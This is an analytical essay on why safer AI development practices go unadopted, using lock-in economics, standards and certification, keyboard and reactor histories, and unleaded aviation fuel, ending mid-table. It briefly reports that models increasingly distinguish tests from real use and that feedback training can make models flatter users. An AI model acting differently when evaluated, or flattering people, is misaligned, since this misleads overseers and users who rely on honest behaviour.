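# Why safer AI development practices go unadopted: lock-in through standards, certification and suppliers

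## When a safer practice exists but is not used

Industries often keep using an older practice for years after engineers have found a safer one, and sometimes after a regulator has approved it. One cause is lock-in, where users stay with a practice because leaving it would be expensive or disruptive for each of them, even if all would gain by moving together. Standards, certificates and dependence on a supplier can each contribute by raising the switching cost, which is the one-time burden of moving from one practice or supplier to another, including delay and retraining. A firm may also doubt that the newer practice is safer, find it too expensive, or expect a rival to pull ahead during the changeover.

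Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) choose between older and safer practices at every stage of their work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with contributions from more than 100 experts, concludes that the existence of effective safeguards does not ensure safety, since adoption varies across developers and settings. How much of that variation comes from lock-in has to be judged choice by choice, so it helps to know where in the work these choices arise.

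### How developers make an AI system, and where they can choose

Developers begin by collecting text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter what remains. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text or other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer who wants a safer model can act before pretraining by filtering out material that teaches dangerous skills.

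Post-training shapes a pretrained model's behaviour through methods that include learning from human or automated feedback. In the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works, but people like agreement, so the model can learn to flatter them. Developers of leading models almost always add adversarial training, in which they construct attacks that would make the model misbehave and train it to handle them properly. They can also try unlearning, which suppresses a specific ability such as knowledge of biological weapons, but it remains fragile and can damage abilities they wanted to keep.

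Developers alternate between post-training and evaluation until the model meets their specifications. During this stage they choose which dangers to test for, how intensively to test, and how much to let outsiders see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has. Developers could also use interpretability methods, which try to read a model's internal computations for signs of trouble. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, began using such analysis in 2025 to study whether its models recognise the situation they are in, but few other developers had done so by early 2026. Meanwhile, evaluation has become harder to trust because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

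The last stages turn a model into a product. Developers connect it to an interface and to tools such as web search, release it, and keep adjusting it afterwards. They can filter its inputs and outputs, which Bengio and colleagues rate as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but filtering requires extra computing. They can confine an AI agent (a system that acts on its own towards a goal) to a sandbox, an environment from which it cannot directly affect the outside world, but this also stops the agent from doing some of the jobs its customers want done. Requiring a person to approve each action is also difficult in a chat service with millions of users. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, nobody can recall them.

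Different companies may carry out different stages of a model's development. A firm that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model can choose its own filters, but the model was pretrained before the firm began working with it.

### Standards, certificates and audits

A standard is an agreed written specification of a product, test or process, binding only if a law, contract or buyer makes it so. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, distinguish technical standards, which specify things like the design of a connector or the procedure for a reliability test, from management standards, which set out how an organisation should handle risk or meet its obligations. Committees write most standards, but a single firm's design can also become a de facto standard because nearly everyone uses it. Their example from AI is CUDA, the chip maker Nvidia's platform for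 running computations on its processors.

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or process meets stated requirements. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes standards, and separate certification bodies check firms against them. ISO itself does not issue certificates, despite the common phrase "ISO certification". Accreditation is formal recognition by an accreditation body that a certification body works to international standards. It is not compulsory, and a certifier without it may still be reputable. ISO's *Conformity assessment* lists regulations and contracts, as well as standards, as sources of the requirements behind a certificate.

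An audit covers more than a product test. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. The result may be a report with reservations rather than a pass.

In the United States, for example, federal law requires every children's product, including toys, to be tested by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has accepted, according to the commission's guidance *Third Party Testing*. There are more than 600 of these laboratories worldwide. The maker sends in samples from the first production batch. If they pass, the maker itself issues a Children's Product Certificate based on the laboratory's results. CPSC's *Initial Testing* also calls for periodic retests, at least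 once a year for most firms.

Suppose the maker now finds a paint that it believes is less toxic. Under the 2012 text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Material change*, a maker must submit new samples for testing and issue a new certificate if it knows or should know that a change in design, manufacturing process or the source of component parts could affect compliance. The rule applies whether the effect would be good or bad, so a better paint can require a retest as readily as a worse one. CPSC's *Material Change Testing* lets the maker retest the changed component part instead of the whole toy, so the obstacle is small for a single paint. It grows with the number of parts that an assessor has approved as a set.

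The extreme case is a certified pipeline, a development process whose tools, data, steps and suppliers an assessor has examined together, so that changing one part can reopen the assessment. Some ordinary product certification is already a little like this. Under the testing laboratory programme run by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, a laboratory tests a sample, inspects the factory before certifying the product, and returns for periodic inspections.

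So far, AI has very little of this system of standards and certification. Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Repurposing the Wheel*, called AI standards nascent, partly because experts had no agreed definition of AI, which made common measures hard to develop. The technology also changed so fast that a standard tied to one design might soon be useless. As of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues judged that the most advanced developers were not yet audited, by which they meant rigorous outside verification with deep access to non-public information. They counted a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance, and judged that the two highest levels were not yet feasible for anyone. No official body appears to certify any method of training a model as the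 safer one.

AI companies already update their systems frequently without giving outside assessors the access to look again, and an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. If regulators made certificates work that way, AI developers would have to retest far more often than toy makers do. Developers might then keep an older training method to protect a certificate, but this is a forecast, and the evidence for it comes from older industries.

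### Approval, standard, supply and use

Discussions of slow adoption tend to conflate four separate questions about a practice: whether a regulator has approved it, whether a standards body has written it into a standard, whether suppliers offer it in the quantity and quality that users need, and whether users have adopted it.

Any of these can hold without the others. Adversarial training spread to nearly every leading model without official certification. CUDA became a standard through use, without a committee adopting it. A regulator can also approve a substitute that nobody yet produces at scale. Or a supplier can offer one that a customer's contract does not mention, and a cautious firm will then keep to whatever the contract names. Approval settles only one of the four questions, and someone who hears that a substitute has been approved may wrongly conclude that the remaining users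 are stubborn.

In AI, use is often the hardest of the four to establish. Researchers have developed methods in which AI tools help people judge a model's answers to difficult questions, which could make human feedback more reliable. Bengio and colleagues note that the public does not know how much developers use these methods to train their most advanced models. Developers may be using some safer practices without disclosing it, and may mention others in company documents without putting them into practice.

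### A test for harmful lock-in

Staying with an older practice is often sensible. It counts as harmful lock-in only if four conditions hold together:

1. The alternative is safer, on good evidence.
2. The alternative is available and permitted.
3. The total gain from moving exceeds the total cost.
4. Users stay because of coordination, certification or supplier barriers.

If the first condition fails, users are right to wait for better evidence. If the second fails, they have nothing to move to, and the question is why nobody supplies or permits the alternative. The third condition compares everyone's gains, including those of people who would otherwise suffer an accident, with all the drawbacks. These include the one-off switching cost and the continuing safety tax, which is the extra money, time and complexity a safer method requires and any capability its user loses. If the drawbacks outweigh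 the gains, staying with the current practice is again reasonable. If only the fourth condition fails, society loses by the delay, but something else is causing it, such as competition.

An example with invented figures shows how lock-in differs from competition. In this example, ten developers use an old method, and switching to a safer one would cost each of them $5 million once. If all ten switch, each receives $8 million in benefits, because auditors then understand the method and suppliers support it. A developer who switches alone receives only $2 million. Switching together would leave the group $30 million better off, but the first to switch would lose $3 million, so nobody does. The developers can escape this lock-in because once nine have switched, the tenth makes a net gain of $3 million by following.

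Now change one figure. Suppose the safer method is slower, and a developer who keeps the old one while the other nine change over wins $10 million of business from them. The tenth developer now does better by staying, even after everyone else has moved. A joint start would not be enough, because each participant would have a reason to drop out, and someone would have to enforce the agreement. From outside, the two situations look the same at the beginning, with ten firms using the old method. (There is a third possibility, in which the gain goes entirely to the public and the firms have no reason of their own to move, together or apart.)

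For AI, the evidence for competitive pressure is currently more direct than the evidence for certification barriers. Two accounts describe competitive pressure that does not depend on certification or inflexible suppliers. Bengio and colleagues report that the pace of development can push companies to prioritize speed over risk management. Brundage and colleagues describe a market in which careful developers spend more on safety, while less careful ones can make similar claims at lower cost.

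The first and third conditions also rule out several methods that might look neglected. Current mathematical proofs that a model satisfies a safety property assume that the test conditions match the conditions of use, and they do not scale to large models. Interpretability tools have not yet been shown to compete with other ways of evaluating a model. Developers who do not rely on either may have read the evidence correctly, though that judgement could change quickly if the tools improve. Content filters work fairly well, but they are already widely used, so there is no lack of adoption to explain.

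The fourth condition is the hardest to establish, because a firm that does not want to adopt the safer practice behaves the same as one that wants to but is held back by a barrier. Firms' own statements help only a little, since it is more comfortable to say "our certificate does not allow it" than "we did not want to pay". Better evidence comes from cases where a barrier was removed, which show whether users then adopted the practice, and from markets where only some users faced the barrier.

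## How an inferior technology stays in use

A worse technology can stay in use even when nobody involved is foolish or dishonest. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) illustrates this with an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. People use both sides at first. When more drivers happen to choose one side, it becomes safer, so others join them until nobody uses the other side. The side that wins need not be the better one. Paying a few drivers to switch would not help, because they would be driving into oncoming traffic.

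Some technologies have increasing returns to adoption, which means they become more valuable to each user as more people use them. Sometimes this is because users need compatible equipment. *Path Dependence*, an economic history article, points out that a railway benefits when more of its neighbours use the same track gauge. In other cases, makers learn from use. Arthur notes that supersonic aircraft improved quickly once they had spent time in the air. Other technologies have diminishing returns. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as builders run out of good places for dams.

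### Arthur's model

In Arthur's model two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, and each has to choose because its old equipment has worn out. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, but they arrive in random order. An adopter's payoff is a private preference plus a gain proportional to the number of earlier adopters:

- payoff from A = preference for A + gain per adopter × earlier adopters of A
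- payoff from B = preference for B + gain per adopter × earlier adopters of B

Someone who prefers B will still choose A if A's lead in adopters is large enough to outweigh that preference. The lead must exceed the preference gap divided by the gain per adopter. If the gap is 2 and each earlier adopter adds 0.1, A must lead by more than 20 adopters.

While the lead is below 20, all adopters choose the technology they prefer, and the lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads over tails. Once A's lead passes 20, those who prefer B choose A too, so B gets no more adopters and A's lead keeps growing. With these figures, the average wait before lock-in for a random walk is a little over 400 arrivals. The market might then be split 218 to 197, so lock-in can begin while the two technologies still have similar numbers of adopters.

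An observer who knew everyone's preferences but not the order in which they arrived could predict that one technology would take the market, but not which one. This is path dependence, meaning that the present outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on present merits. It disappears if the gain per adopter is zero or negative, because the market then splits about evenly whatever the order.

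Arthur also concluded that small subsidies for the trailing technology have no effect, and that it is difficult to use large ones to keep both technologies alive. Suppose A now leads by 200 users. For someone who prefers B, A is ahead by 18 (a gain of 20 from the larger number of users, less the preference of 2). A subsidy of 17 for each new adopter of B changes nobody's choice. A subsidy of 23 changes everyone's, including those who prefer A, and the market moves to B.

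So far neither technology is worse, because half the adopters prefer A and half prefer B. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of this work, concluded that the winning path is not necessarily efficient. In one of its examples, which Liebowitz and Margolis later criticized in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, all the adopters are alike. The first gets a payoff of 10 from A and only 4 from B, so he chooses A, and everyone after him does the same. But B improves faster with use. If everyone had chosen B, they would have been better off once there were more than 30 adopters, or more than 50 if early adopters never share in the later improvements.

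In the 1983 paper, Arthur wrote that the most common real case fits none of his models exactly. Users adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time conditions change, they have built skills and equipment around it. His examples include the 1950s programming language FORTRAN and the American colour television system. A safer practice that arrives late faces the same obstacle. With the figures above, if more than 20 users have adopted the older practice before the safer one appears, newcomers who prefer the safer one by 2 will still choose the older.

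Arthur kept his model simple by assuming that adopters cannot wait and gain nothing from people who adopt after them, so they have no need to forecast. He also assumed that nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win early users. Critics have focused on these simplifications.

### A worked example with 100 users

In Arthur's model, adopters choose once and keep what they chose. For safety, it matters more whether people who already use an older practice will leave it. As an invented example, suppose 100 people use a practice that is worth 10 to each of them plus 0.1 for each of its users. A safer practice is worth 14 to each person who adopts it, plus 0.1 for each of its users.

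| Users on the safer practice | Each user of the older practice gets | Each user of the safer practice gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – |
| 1 | 19.9 | 14.1 |
| 30 | 17 | 17 |
| 31 | 16.9 | 17.1 |
| 100 | – | 24 |

All 100 users would gain 4 by moving to the new practice together, but anyone who moves alone falls from 20 to about 14. Critical mass, the number of adopters beyond which each remaining user does better by switching, is 30. Below that number, anyone who switches loses, and those who have already switched would rather go back. The same 100 people, with the same preferences, could therefore settle on either practice.

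With a switching cost of 5 per user, a joint move leaves everyone with 19, compared with 20 for staying, so staying is efficient. The safer practice would still have been the right choice for a group that had not yet adopted either one.

If the switching cost is 3, a joint move is worth making, since it leaves each user with 21. But critical mass rises from 30 to 45, because users who hesitate over the cost wait for more others to switch first. Anything that raises the switching cost, such as a new round of testing, therefore reduces what the group can gain from the safer practice and increases the number who must adopt it before the rest will.

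These sums count only what the users gain. Suppose each switch also spares other people 2 in accident losses. With a switching cost of 5, the move would then be worth 21 to society, against 20 for staying, but the users would still refuse to switch, even if they acted together.

### Why firms wait for each other

The 100 users are stuck only if each expects the others to stay. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) examines when sensible firms would expect this. It finds that if firms know each other's preferences and all prefer the new standard, they will move to it.

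To see why, suppose the ten developers in the earlier example decide in turn and can see what the others have done. Each would gain $3 million if they all switched and lose $3 million by switching alone. If nine have switched, the tenth gains by following. The ninth knows this, so it will switch if eight have. The same reasoning applies to each earlier developer, so the first can switch, confident that the other nine will follow. The ten therefore stay stuck only if they doubt that the others would follow.

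Farrell and Saloner considered two firms that each know how much they want a new standard but not how much the other does. A very keen firm switches at once, and an unwilling firm never does. A firm in between would gladly follow the other but won't switch first, because it might end up alone. If both firms are like this, each waits for the other and neither switches, although both would be better off if they both did. Economists call this excess inertia.

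Small doubts about whether others will follow matter more in a larger group. If the first of ten developers thinks each of the others has a 90 percent chance of following, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all nine follow is about 39 percent.

Two firms that both prefer a new standard can stop waiting for each other by saying so, since neither has a reason to lie. Farrell and Saloner found that talking is less useful when one firm prefers the old standard, and can then make the inertia worse. This suggests that secrecy may discourage AI developers from changing their training methods, because a developer that does not know which methods its rivals would like to use has little reason to expect them to follow its lead. Whether this has ever held back a safer method is unknown.

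### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* in 1985. Christopher Sholes, who patented a typewriter in 1868, tried several arrangements of the keys, partly because the metal bars carrying the letters jammed when neighbouring ones rose in quick succession. Remington bought the rights in 1873 and sold the machine with almost the layout people use today. Later machines did not jam in this way, but they kept the layout.

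*Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (Kay, 2011) summarises David's three-part explanation of why the QWERTY keyboard stayed in use. The keyboard and the typist's skill had to match, so employers bought the layout that typists knew, and typists learned the one that employers had. A common layout made training cheaper to provide and more useful to typists who changed jobs. Typists also found it difficult to unlearn a layout. In 1936 August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a layout that he claimed was faster, less tiring and easier to learn, but hardly anyone adopted it.

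QWERTY's survival counts as harmful lock-in only if Dvorak's layout was enough of an improvement to repay the cost of switching. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. The strongest claim for Dvorak comes from a 1944 US Navy study, which reported that the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis struggled to find a copy of the study and eventually got one from an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts.

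*Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) describes a Navy experiment in which fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards for two hours a day. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent. Eighteen others had extra training on QWERTY and improved by 28 percent from 29 words a minute. But the experimenters compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while for the QWERTY group they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. It is also unclear how the Navy chose the typists. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, ran the experiment himself, according to Earle Strong, a professor who later tested keyboards for the US government.

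Liebowitz and Margolis are themselves a little careless about the ten days, sometimes counting them from the start of training. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a more sympathetic account, reports that the Navy typists needed 52 hours on average to regain their old speed. At two hours a day that is 26 days, so the claim makes sense only if the ten days are counted from the end of training. The criticism of the experiment's design does not depend on how the days are counted.

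Better studies of typing found a much smaller advantage for Dvorak. Kay notes that in the three studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite, Dvorak typists were 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent faster. Liebowitz and Margolis interpret these results as showing no clear advantage. Kay replies that in a competitive market, even an advantage of a few percent should be enough for the better product to win, unless something is blocking it.

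Kay's reply works well for new typists, who have to learn some layout anyway, but less well for experienced ones. If retraining takes 83 hours and makes a typist 5 percent faster, she needs about 1,700 hours of typing to make up the time, most of a working year. An employer who expected her to leave before then would have been right not to pay for it.

Kay also calculated that if Sholes had assigned letters to rows at random, all seven different letters of "typewriter" would have landed in the top letter row about once in 5,000 tries. This supports the old story that he put them there so that salesmen could type the word easily. Kay found that QWERTY solved the jamming problem about as well as its designers could have managed in 1873. So an early and temporary problem did shape the keyboard, as David said. But Kay assumes without testing that David's barriers kept QWERTY in place afterwards.

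Computers have since removed one of those barriers, the scarcity of Dvorak machines. Users can now change the layout in the settings, but very few do. Shared machines and the letters printed on the keys still favour QWERTY, but if scarcity had been the main obstacle, more people would probably have switched by now.

### Light water reactors

Robin Cowan applied the same theory to a technology where safety matters more, in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990). Most nuclear power stations use light water reactors, in which ordinary water both cools the core and slows the neutrons to keep the reaction going. The US Navy chose this design for its submarines, which needed a compact power source, and paid for much of the early engineering. When American utilities began to order reactors, the manufacturers already knew how to build this kind. Each new plant added to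 their experience, and by the time other designs were ready for the market, light water was well established. The original buyer had wanted something different from what the later ones needed. (Some AI researchers make a similar argument, known as the hardware lottery, about methods that succeed because they suit the available chips.)

Cowan's account of how light water reactors got their lead is better supported than the claim that they were the inferior design. Their main rivals were reactors that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and reactors with a graphite core cooled by gas. Both rivals had real advantages. Canada's heavy water reactors run on natural uranium and can refuel without shutting down, and a large graphite core heats up slowly if its cooling fails. But in the Canadian design the reaction tends to speed up if the cooling water boils away, and Britain's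 advanced gas-cooled reactors ran far behind schedule and over budget. It is hard to say that either was safer overall than light water.

Judging whether light water was the better reactor technology is especially hard because engineers gained so much more experience with it. In Cowan's 1991 model, which Liebowitz and Margolis discuss, each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about how good it is, so a technology that gets few trials stays less developed and less well understood. Liebowitz and Margolis add that one cannot define which technology is superior apart from what people have learned by using them. A new safety practice has the same difficulty, because its supporters need an operating record to show that it is safer and cannot get one until somebody uses it.

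### How often markets get stuck

Liebowitz and Margolis object more broadly that writers on path dependence conflate three different claims. In first-degree path dependence, early choices have lasting effects but do no harm, as when two products are equally good and one happens to win. In the second degree, people later regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew at the time. In the third degree, people know of a better, feasible arrangement but still fail to reach it. Only the third degree is a market failure, and it comes closest to harmful lock-in in the four-part test. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common but argue that the third is rare, and that it seems plausible because it is conflated with the others.

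Liebowitz and Margolis count a better outcome as feasible only if the gain exceeds the cost of reaching it. In the 100-user example with a switching cost of 3, a joint move would gain the group 100 in total. If it cost 150 to bring the users together, Liebowitz and Margolis would say that there was no failure, because the cost of organising is as real as any other. That is reasonable, but the argument depends on an estimate of that cost, and anyone defending the theory of efficient markets can always suppose that it would have been too high.

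Liebowitz and Margolis's main evidence is the contest between two formats for home video recorders. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a later restatement of the theory, gives VHS as an example of an inferior technology that won. Liebowitz and Margolis give a different account. Sony began selling its Betamax machines in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In 1977 RCA brought out a VHS machine that could record for four hours, twice as long as Sony's. VHS was outselling Beta within months, and by mid-1979 it was doing so by more than two to one. In four tests, a consumer magazine had found the VHS picture better twice, the Beta picture better once, and no difference once.

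An early lead did not protect Beta from a rival with an advantage that buyers cared about. This fits Arthur's model, in which the leader needs a larger lead to be secure when the preference gap is larger. The example is less encouraging for safer AI practices, because a buyer can see at once that a tape holds a whole football game, but few can see that one development process is less likely than another to cause an accident.

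Liebowitz and Margolis also explain how a better technology can overcome a bad start. Its owner can pay early adopters and recover the money from later ones. For example, a landowner can offer cheap leases to the first firms in a new business district, and a patent holder can charge early users low prices. In the 100-user example, an owner of the safer practice could subsidise the first 30 users and charge the other 70.

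This answer works well where someone owns the technology, but Arthur's model was explicitly about technologies that nobody owns, as is the case with many safety methods. A researcher who publishes a better way to train a model cannot charge for it later, and so has no reason to pay anyone to adopt it first. Liebowitz and Margolis also expect those who would gain from a change to pay for it, but people who might be spared an accident do not know who they are. Their argument is also about voluntary exchange, so it is weaker where a law or certification requirement blocks the change, because an owner cannot remove a legal requirement by cutting the price.

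The market evidence favors Liebowitz and Margolis. Arthur's 1989 article has more than 13,000 citations, according to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, yet every standard example of an inferior technology winning is contested. Arthur showed that harmful lock-in is possible, and David and Cowan showed that early events can decide which technology people use. None of them established that users would have gained more from switching than it cost them.

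### Delegating work to AI

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's equation to people who use AI in their work. They can check what the AI produces, or they can accept it with little scrutiny, which Hila calls instrumental delegation. When *n* people delegate in this way, the payoff to each of them is:

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*) / *C* + *r* × *n*

Here *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take, and *r* is the gain from doing as others do. In Arthur's version the first term is a fixed preference. In Hila's it falls as delegation spreads, because undetected errors accumulate and people become worse at judging the results. (The text allows quality to rise at first and then fall beyond some threshold, but the formula has it falling from the start.)

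The outcome depends on which term changes faster. Suppose the effort is 2, each additional user lowers quality by 0.1, and the gain from company is 0.1. One more user takes 0.05 off the first term and adds 0.1 to the second, so delegating becomes more attractive even as its results get worse. If the gain from company were only 0.03, delegating would become less attractive. Hila gives no values for these quantities, so the equation does not show which case is real. It also covers only people who delegate, and calculating the critical mass needed to bring checking back would require a matching equation for people who check.

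Hila describes the resulting lock-in as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by delegating no matter what the others do, although all would be better off if everyone checked. This is closer to the earlier case of developers who could win business from one another than to Arthur's model. Hila suggests remedies including audits, penalties and rules on disclosing the use of AI. These suit a prisoner's dilemma because they change what each person gains by delegating.

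The paper reports no data or simulation, and it is about how people use AI, not how developers train it. To test its argument, researchers would have to measure whether errors become more common as more people in a workplace delegate, and whether people who keep checking fall behind colleagues who don't.

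## Two approved alternatives that spread slowly: unleaded aviation fuel and recombinant endotoxin tests

The keyboard and reactor disputes are about whether the losing technology was any better. In two more recent cases a regulator has accepted the newer product, which makes it easier to see what else keeps people from using it. The products are unleaded fuel for small aircraft and a laboratory test for bacterial toxins in injected drugs, which replaces a test made with horseshoe crab blood.

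### Why small aircraft still burn lead

Most small propeller aircraft have piston engines that run on an aviation petrol called avgas. Refiners have added lead to it since 1921 to raise its octane rating, a measure of how well a fuel resists knock. Knock happens when some of the fuel and air in a cylinder explodes on its own instead of burning smoothly, and at high power it can wreck an engine within minutes. Cars stopped using leaded petrol decades ago, but manufacturers designed many aircraft engines for it. The usual grade is 100LL (100 octane, low lead). According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), the United States has about 175,000 active piston aircraft, which burned an estimated 180 million gallons of 100LL in 2023.

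A litre of 100LL, or "low lead" fuel, can still contain 0.56 grams of lead, so a year's supply could carry about 380 tonnes. Lead harms children's brains, and scientists know of no safe level. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally concluded that lead from aircraft burning leaded fuel contributes to air pollution that endangers public health. The effect on any one child is probably small. AVweb's *Colorado’s Rocky Mountain Metro Airport Launches Unleaded Avgas* reports that Colorado's health department found "a small but statistically significant effect" on blood lead in children living near airports. At Centennial Airport near Denver, one of the country's busiest for small aircraft, an EPA study measured 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air, well under the legal limit of 0.15.

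Lower-powered engines can run on unleaded fuel. Swift Fuels, an Indiana company, sells a 94-octane unleaded fuel, UL94, which it says over 70 percent of American piston aircraft could use. Sweden has had unleaded avgas since 1981. In *The Last Leaded Fuel, Part 2*, a pilot's angry account of the American delay, Papaefstathiou (2026) blames the industry's insistence on a single fuel for every engine. That insistence did shape official policy, since the FAA set up its main testing programme in 2014 to find a fuel for the whole fleet. But it had a practical reason. Many small airports have only one avgas tank, and if they filled it with UL94, aircraft that need 100 octane couldn't refuel there.

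Finding one fuel for every engine was hard. Before the FAA programme began, an industry group had evaluated 279 experimental fuels and run engines on nearly 80 unleaded blends. The ideal was a "drop-in" fuel, which would meet the existing standard for 100LL and so need no new paperwork. Synthetic jet fuel has this advantage, because it counts as ordinary jet fuel once it is blended to the right specification. The FAA has concluded that a drop-in replacement for 100LL is not feasible. One obstacle is that the standard requires properties an unleaded fuel cannot have.

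### What the FAA approved in 2022

In September 2022 the FAA approved G100UL, a 100-octane unleaded fuel from General Aviation Modifications, Inc. (GAMI), a small Oklahoma company. The approval was a supplemental type certificate, which permits a change to an aircraft's or engine's certified design. It covered every spark-ignition piston engine in the FAA's records and every airplane that uses one, but not helicopters.

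Each owner must still obtain the certificate for their own aircraft. A mechanic then replaces the label beside the fuel tank, adds pages to the flight manual and makes a logbook entry. This is a minor expense. Centennial Airport paid about $10,000 in total for the equivalent UL94 certificates for about 103 aircraft. GAMI charges differently for its certificate, but the paperwork does not look like the main obstacle for owners.

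The obstacle was larger for the businesses that had to store and sell the fuel. To get a supplemental type certificate, a company must show that each aircraft and engine model meets the safety rules when it uses the new fuel. The company does not have to show that the fuel performs as well as 100LL, and it keeps the test data. The FAA does not examine whether the fuel is compatible with the tanks, trucks and hoses that carry it to the aircraft, so its approval of G100UL left open whether the fuel would damage a seller's equipment.

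A second route, fleet authorization, resolves more of these questions. The FAA runs the tests itself, with advice from engine makers and fuel companies, and the tests cover materials used in the supply chain. Owners do not have to buy a certificate. But the fuel must have a specification from ASTM International, whose committees of industry experts write voluntary standards. Refiners, distributors, engine makers and users all review the data before the committee agrees on a specification.

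GAMI's fuel came onto the market without the ASTM specification that most of the trade was used to seeing. The company relied instead on its own specification, which the FAA reviewed and accepted. It has objected that the ASTM process gives a say to firms with competing interests.

G100UL also reached the market slowly. The trading company Vitol made the first large batch, about a million gallons, in 2024, and public sales began in California late that year. Two airports sold the fuel by early 2025 and four by summer 2026, when the FAA put total production at just over a million gallons, about as much avgas as American aircraft burn in two days. Vitol's first batch probably accounts for most of that total.

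### Liability and the missing standard

At most airports, private companies called fixed-base operators sell the fuel. If an engine fails after one of them fills the tank, the aircraft's owner or the owner's family may sue. If the fuel has an ASTM specification, the seller can defend it by showing that it met an independent standard.

The National Academies' *Transitioning to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), a guide from the US science advisory body, includes interviews with airports that had begun to sell UL94. At Centennial, neither the airport nor its fuel sellers would support any unleaded fuel that lacked either FAA authorization or an ASTM standard. The airport in Naples, Florida, which runs its own fuel business, said it would probably not switch to a fuel without an ASTM standard. The National Academies advise airports that require ASTM standards, whether as policy or because of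 liability, to rule out fuels without one at the first step.

These airports had already gone to considerable trouble to supply UL94. Centennial's largest seller converted a 30,000-gallon tank and a truck, and Naples converted a 20,000-gallon tank. They were willing to pay for unleaded fuel but still ruled out G100UL, which is fairly good evidence that the missing standard itself mattered and was not just an excuse to avoid handling a new fuel. However, the fuels also differed in that UL94 had been in use for years.

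Engine makers add to the caution. Papaefstathiou quotes Lycoming, whose engines power much of the training fleet, as saying that it "generally does not support the STC process" (STC stands for supplemental type certificate). An owner who uses a fuel approved this way may worry about the warranty, even though the FAA allows the fuel.

The missing standard also affected a court case in California. In 2014 a group of avgas sellers settled a lawsuit with the Center for Environmental Health, a campaign group, by agreeing to sell the lowest-lead fuel that was commercially available. When G100UL went on sale, the campaigners asked a judge to enforce the agreement. The judge refused in 2025, finding that G100UL was not commercially available under the terms of the settlement, partly because it had no ASTM specification. The sellers could therefore keep declining to sell the fuel, and while they do,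 few pilots can gain the experience with it that might reassure them.

California has since passed a law banning the sale of leaded avgas from January 1, 2031. An earlier version would have started the ban in 2026, and Papaefstathiou blames the aviation lobby for the delay.

### The duty to keep leaded fuel on sale

A 2024 federal law protects 100LL during the changeover. Airports that take federal grants may not restrict its use before the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska, unless an acceptable replacement is available sooner. The replacement must suit nearly all piston aircraft and meet either an industry consensus standard or another standard that the FAA accepts. In announcing its plan, the FAA (2026) said that it encourages airports to introduce unleaded fuel while enforcing the requirement to keep offering 100LL.

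This duty has a good safety argument behind it. If an airport dropped 100LL, a pilot whose engine needed 100 octane might arrive low on fuel and find only UL94, which could make the engine knock. But the duty means that an airport that wants to add unleaded fuel must run two supplies side by side. To convert a tank, the operator has to drain it, flush the pipes and hoses with at least one and a half times their volume, replace every filter and change the labels. If the airport has no spare tank, someone has to buy one or bring the fuel in by truck.

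Long Beach Airport in California chose to supply unleaded fuel from a truck. The fuel seller's 1,000-gallon truck was not allowed on public roads, so the seller had to haul it to another airport, fill it with UL94 and haul it back. Transport costs like this made the unleaded fuel $2 to $4 a gallon more expensive than 100LL, and the city later agreed to pay the difference.

Papaefstathiou thinks the duty is why nobody is in a hurry to produce a replacement. That seems too strong, because three companies are working on one. But the legal duty does maintain the old fuel's network and so preserves its greatest advantage, which is that a pilot can land almost anywhere and expect to find it. Avgas therefore has increasing returns to adoption.

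### Three fuels that do not mix

G100UL also has two rivals, both of which have gone further with ASTM.

| Fuel | Company | Approval | ASTM specification | US sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G100UL | GAMI | Supplemental type certificate, 2022 | None | Four airports, summer 2026 |
| 100R | Swift Fuels | Supplemental type certificate, 2024, expanded 2026; also seeking fleet authorization | For production, September 2025 | Five sites, July 2026 |
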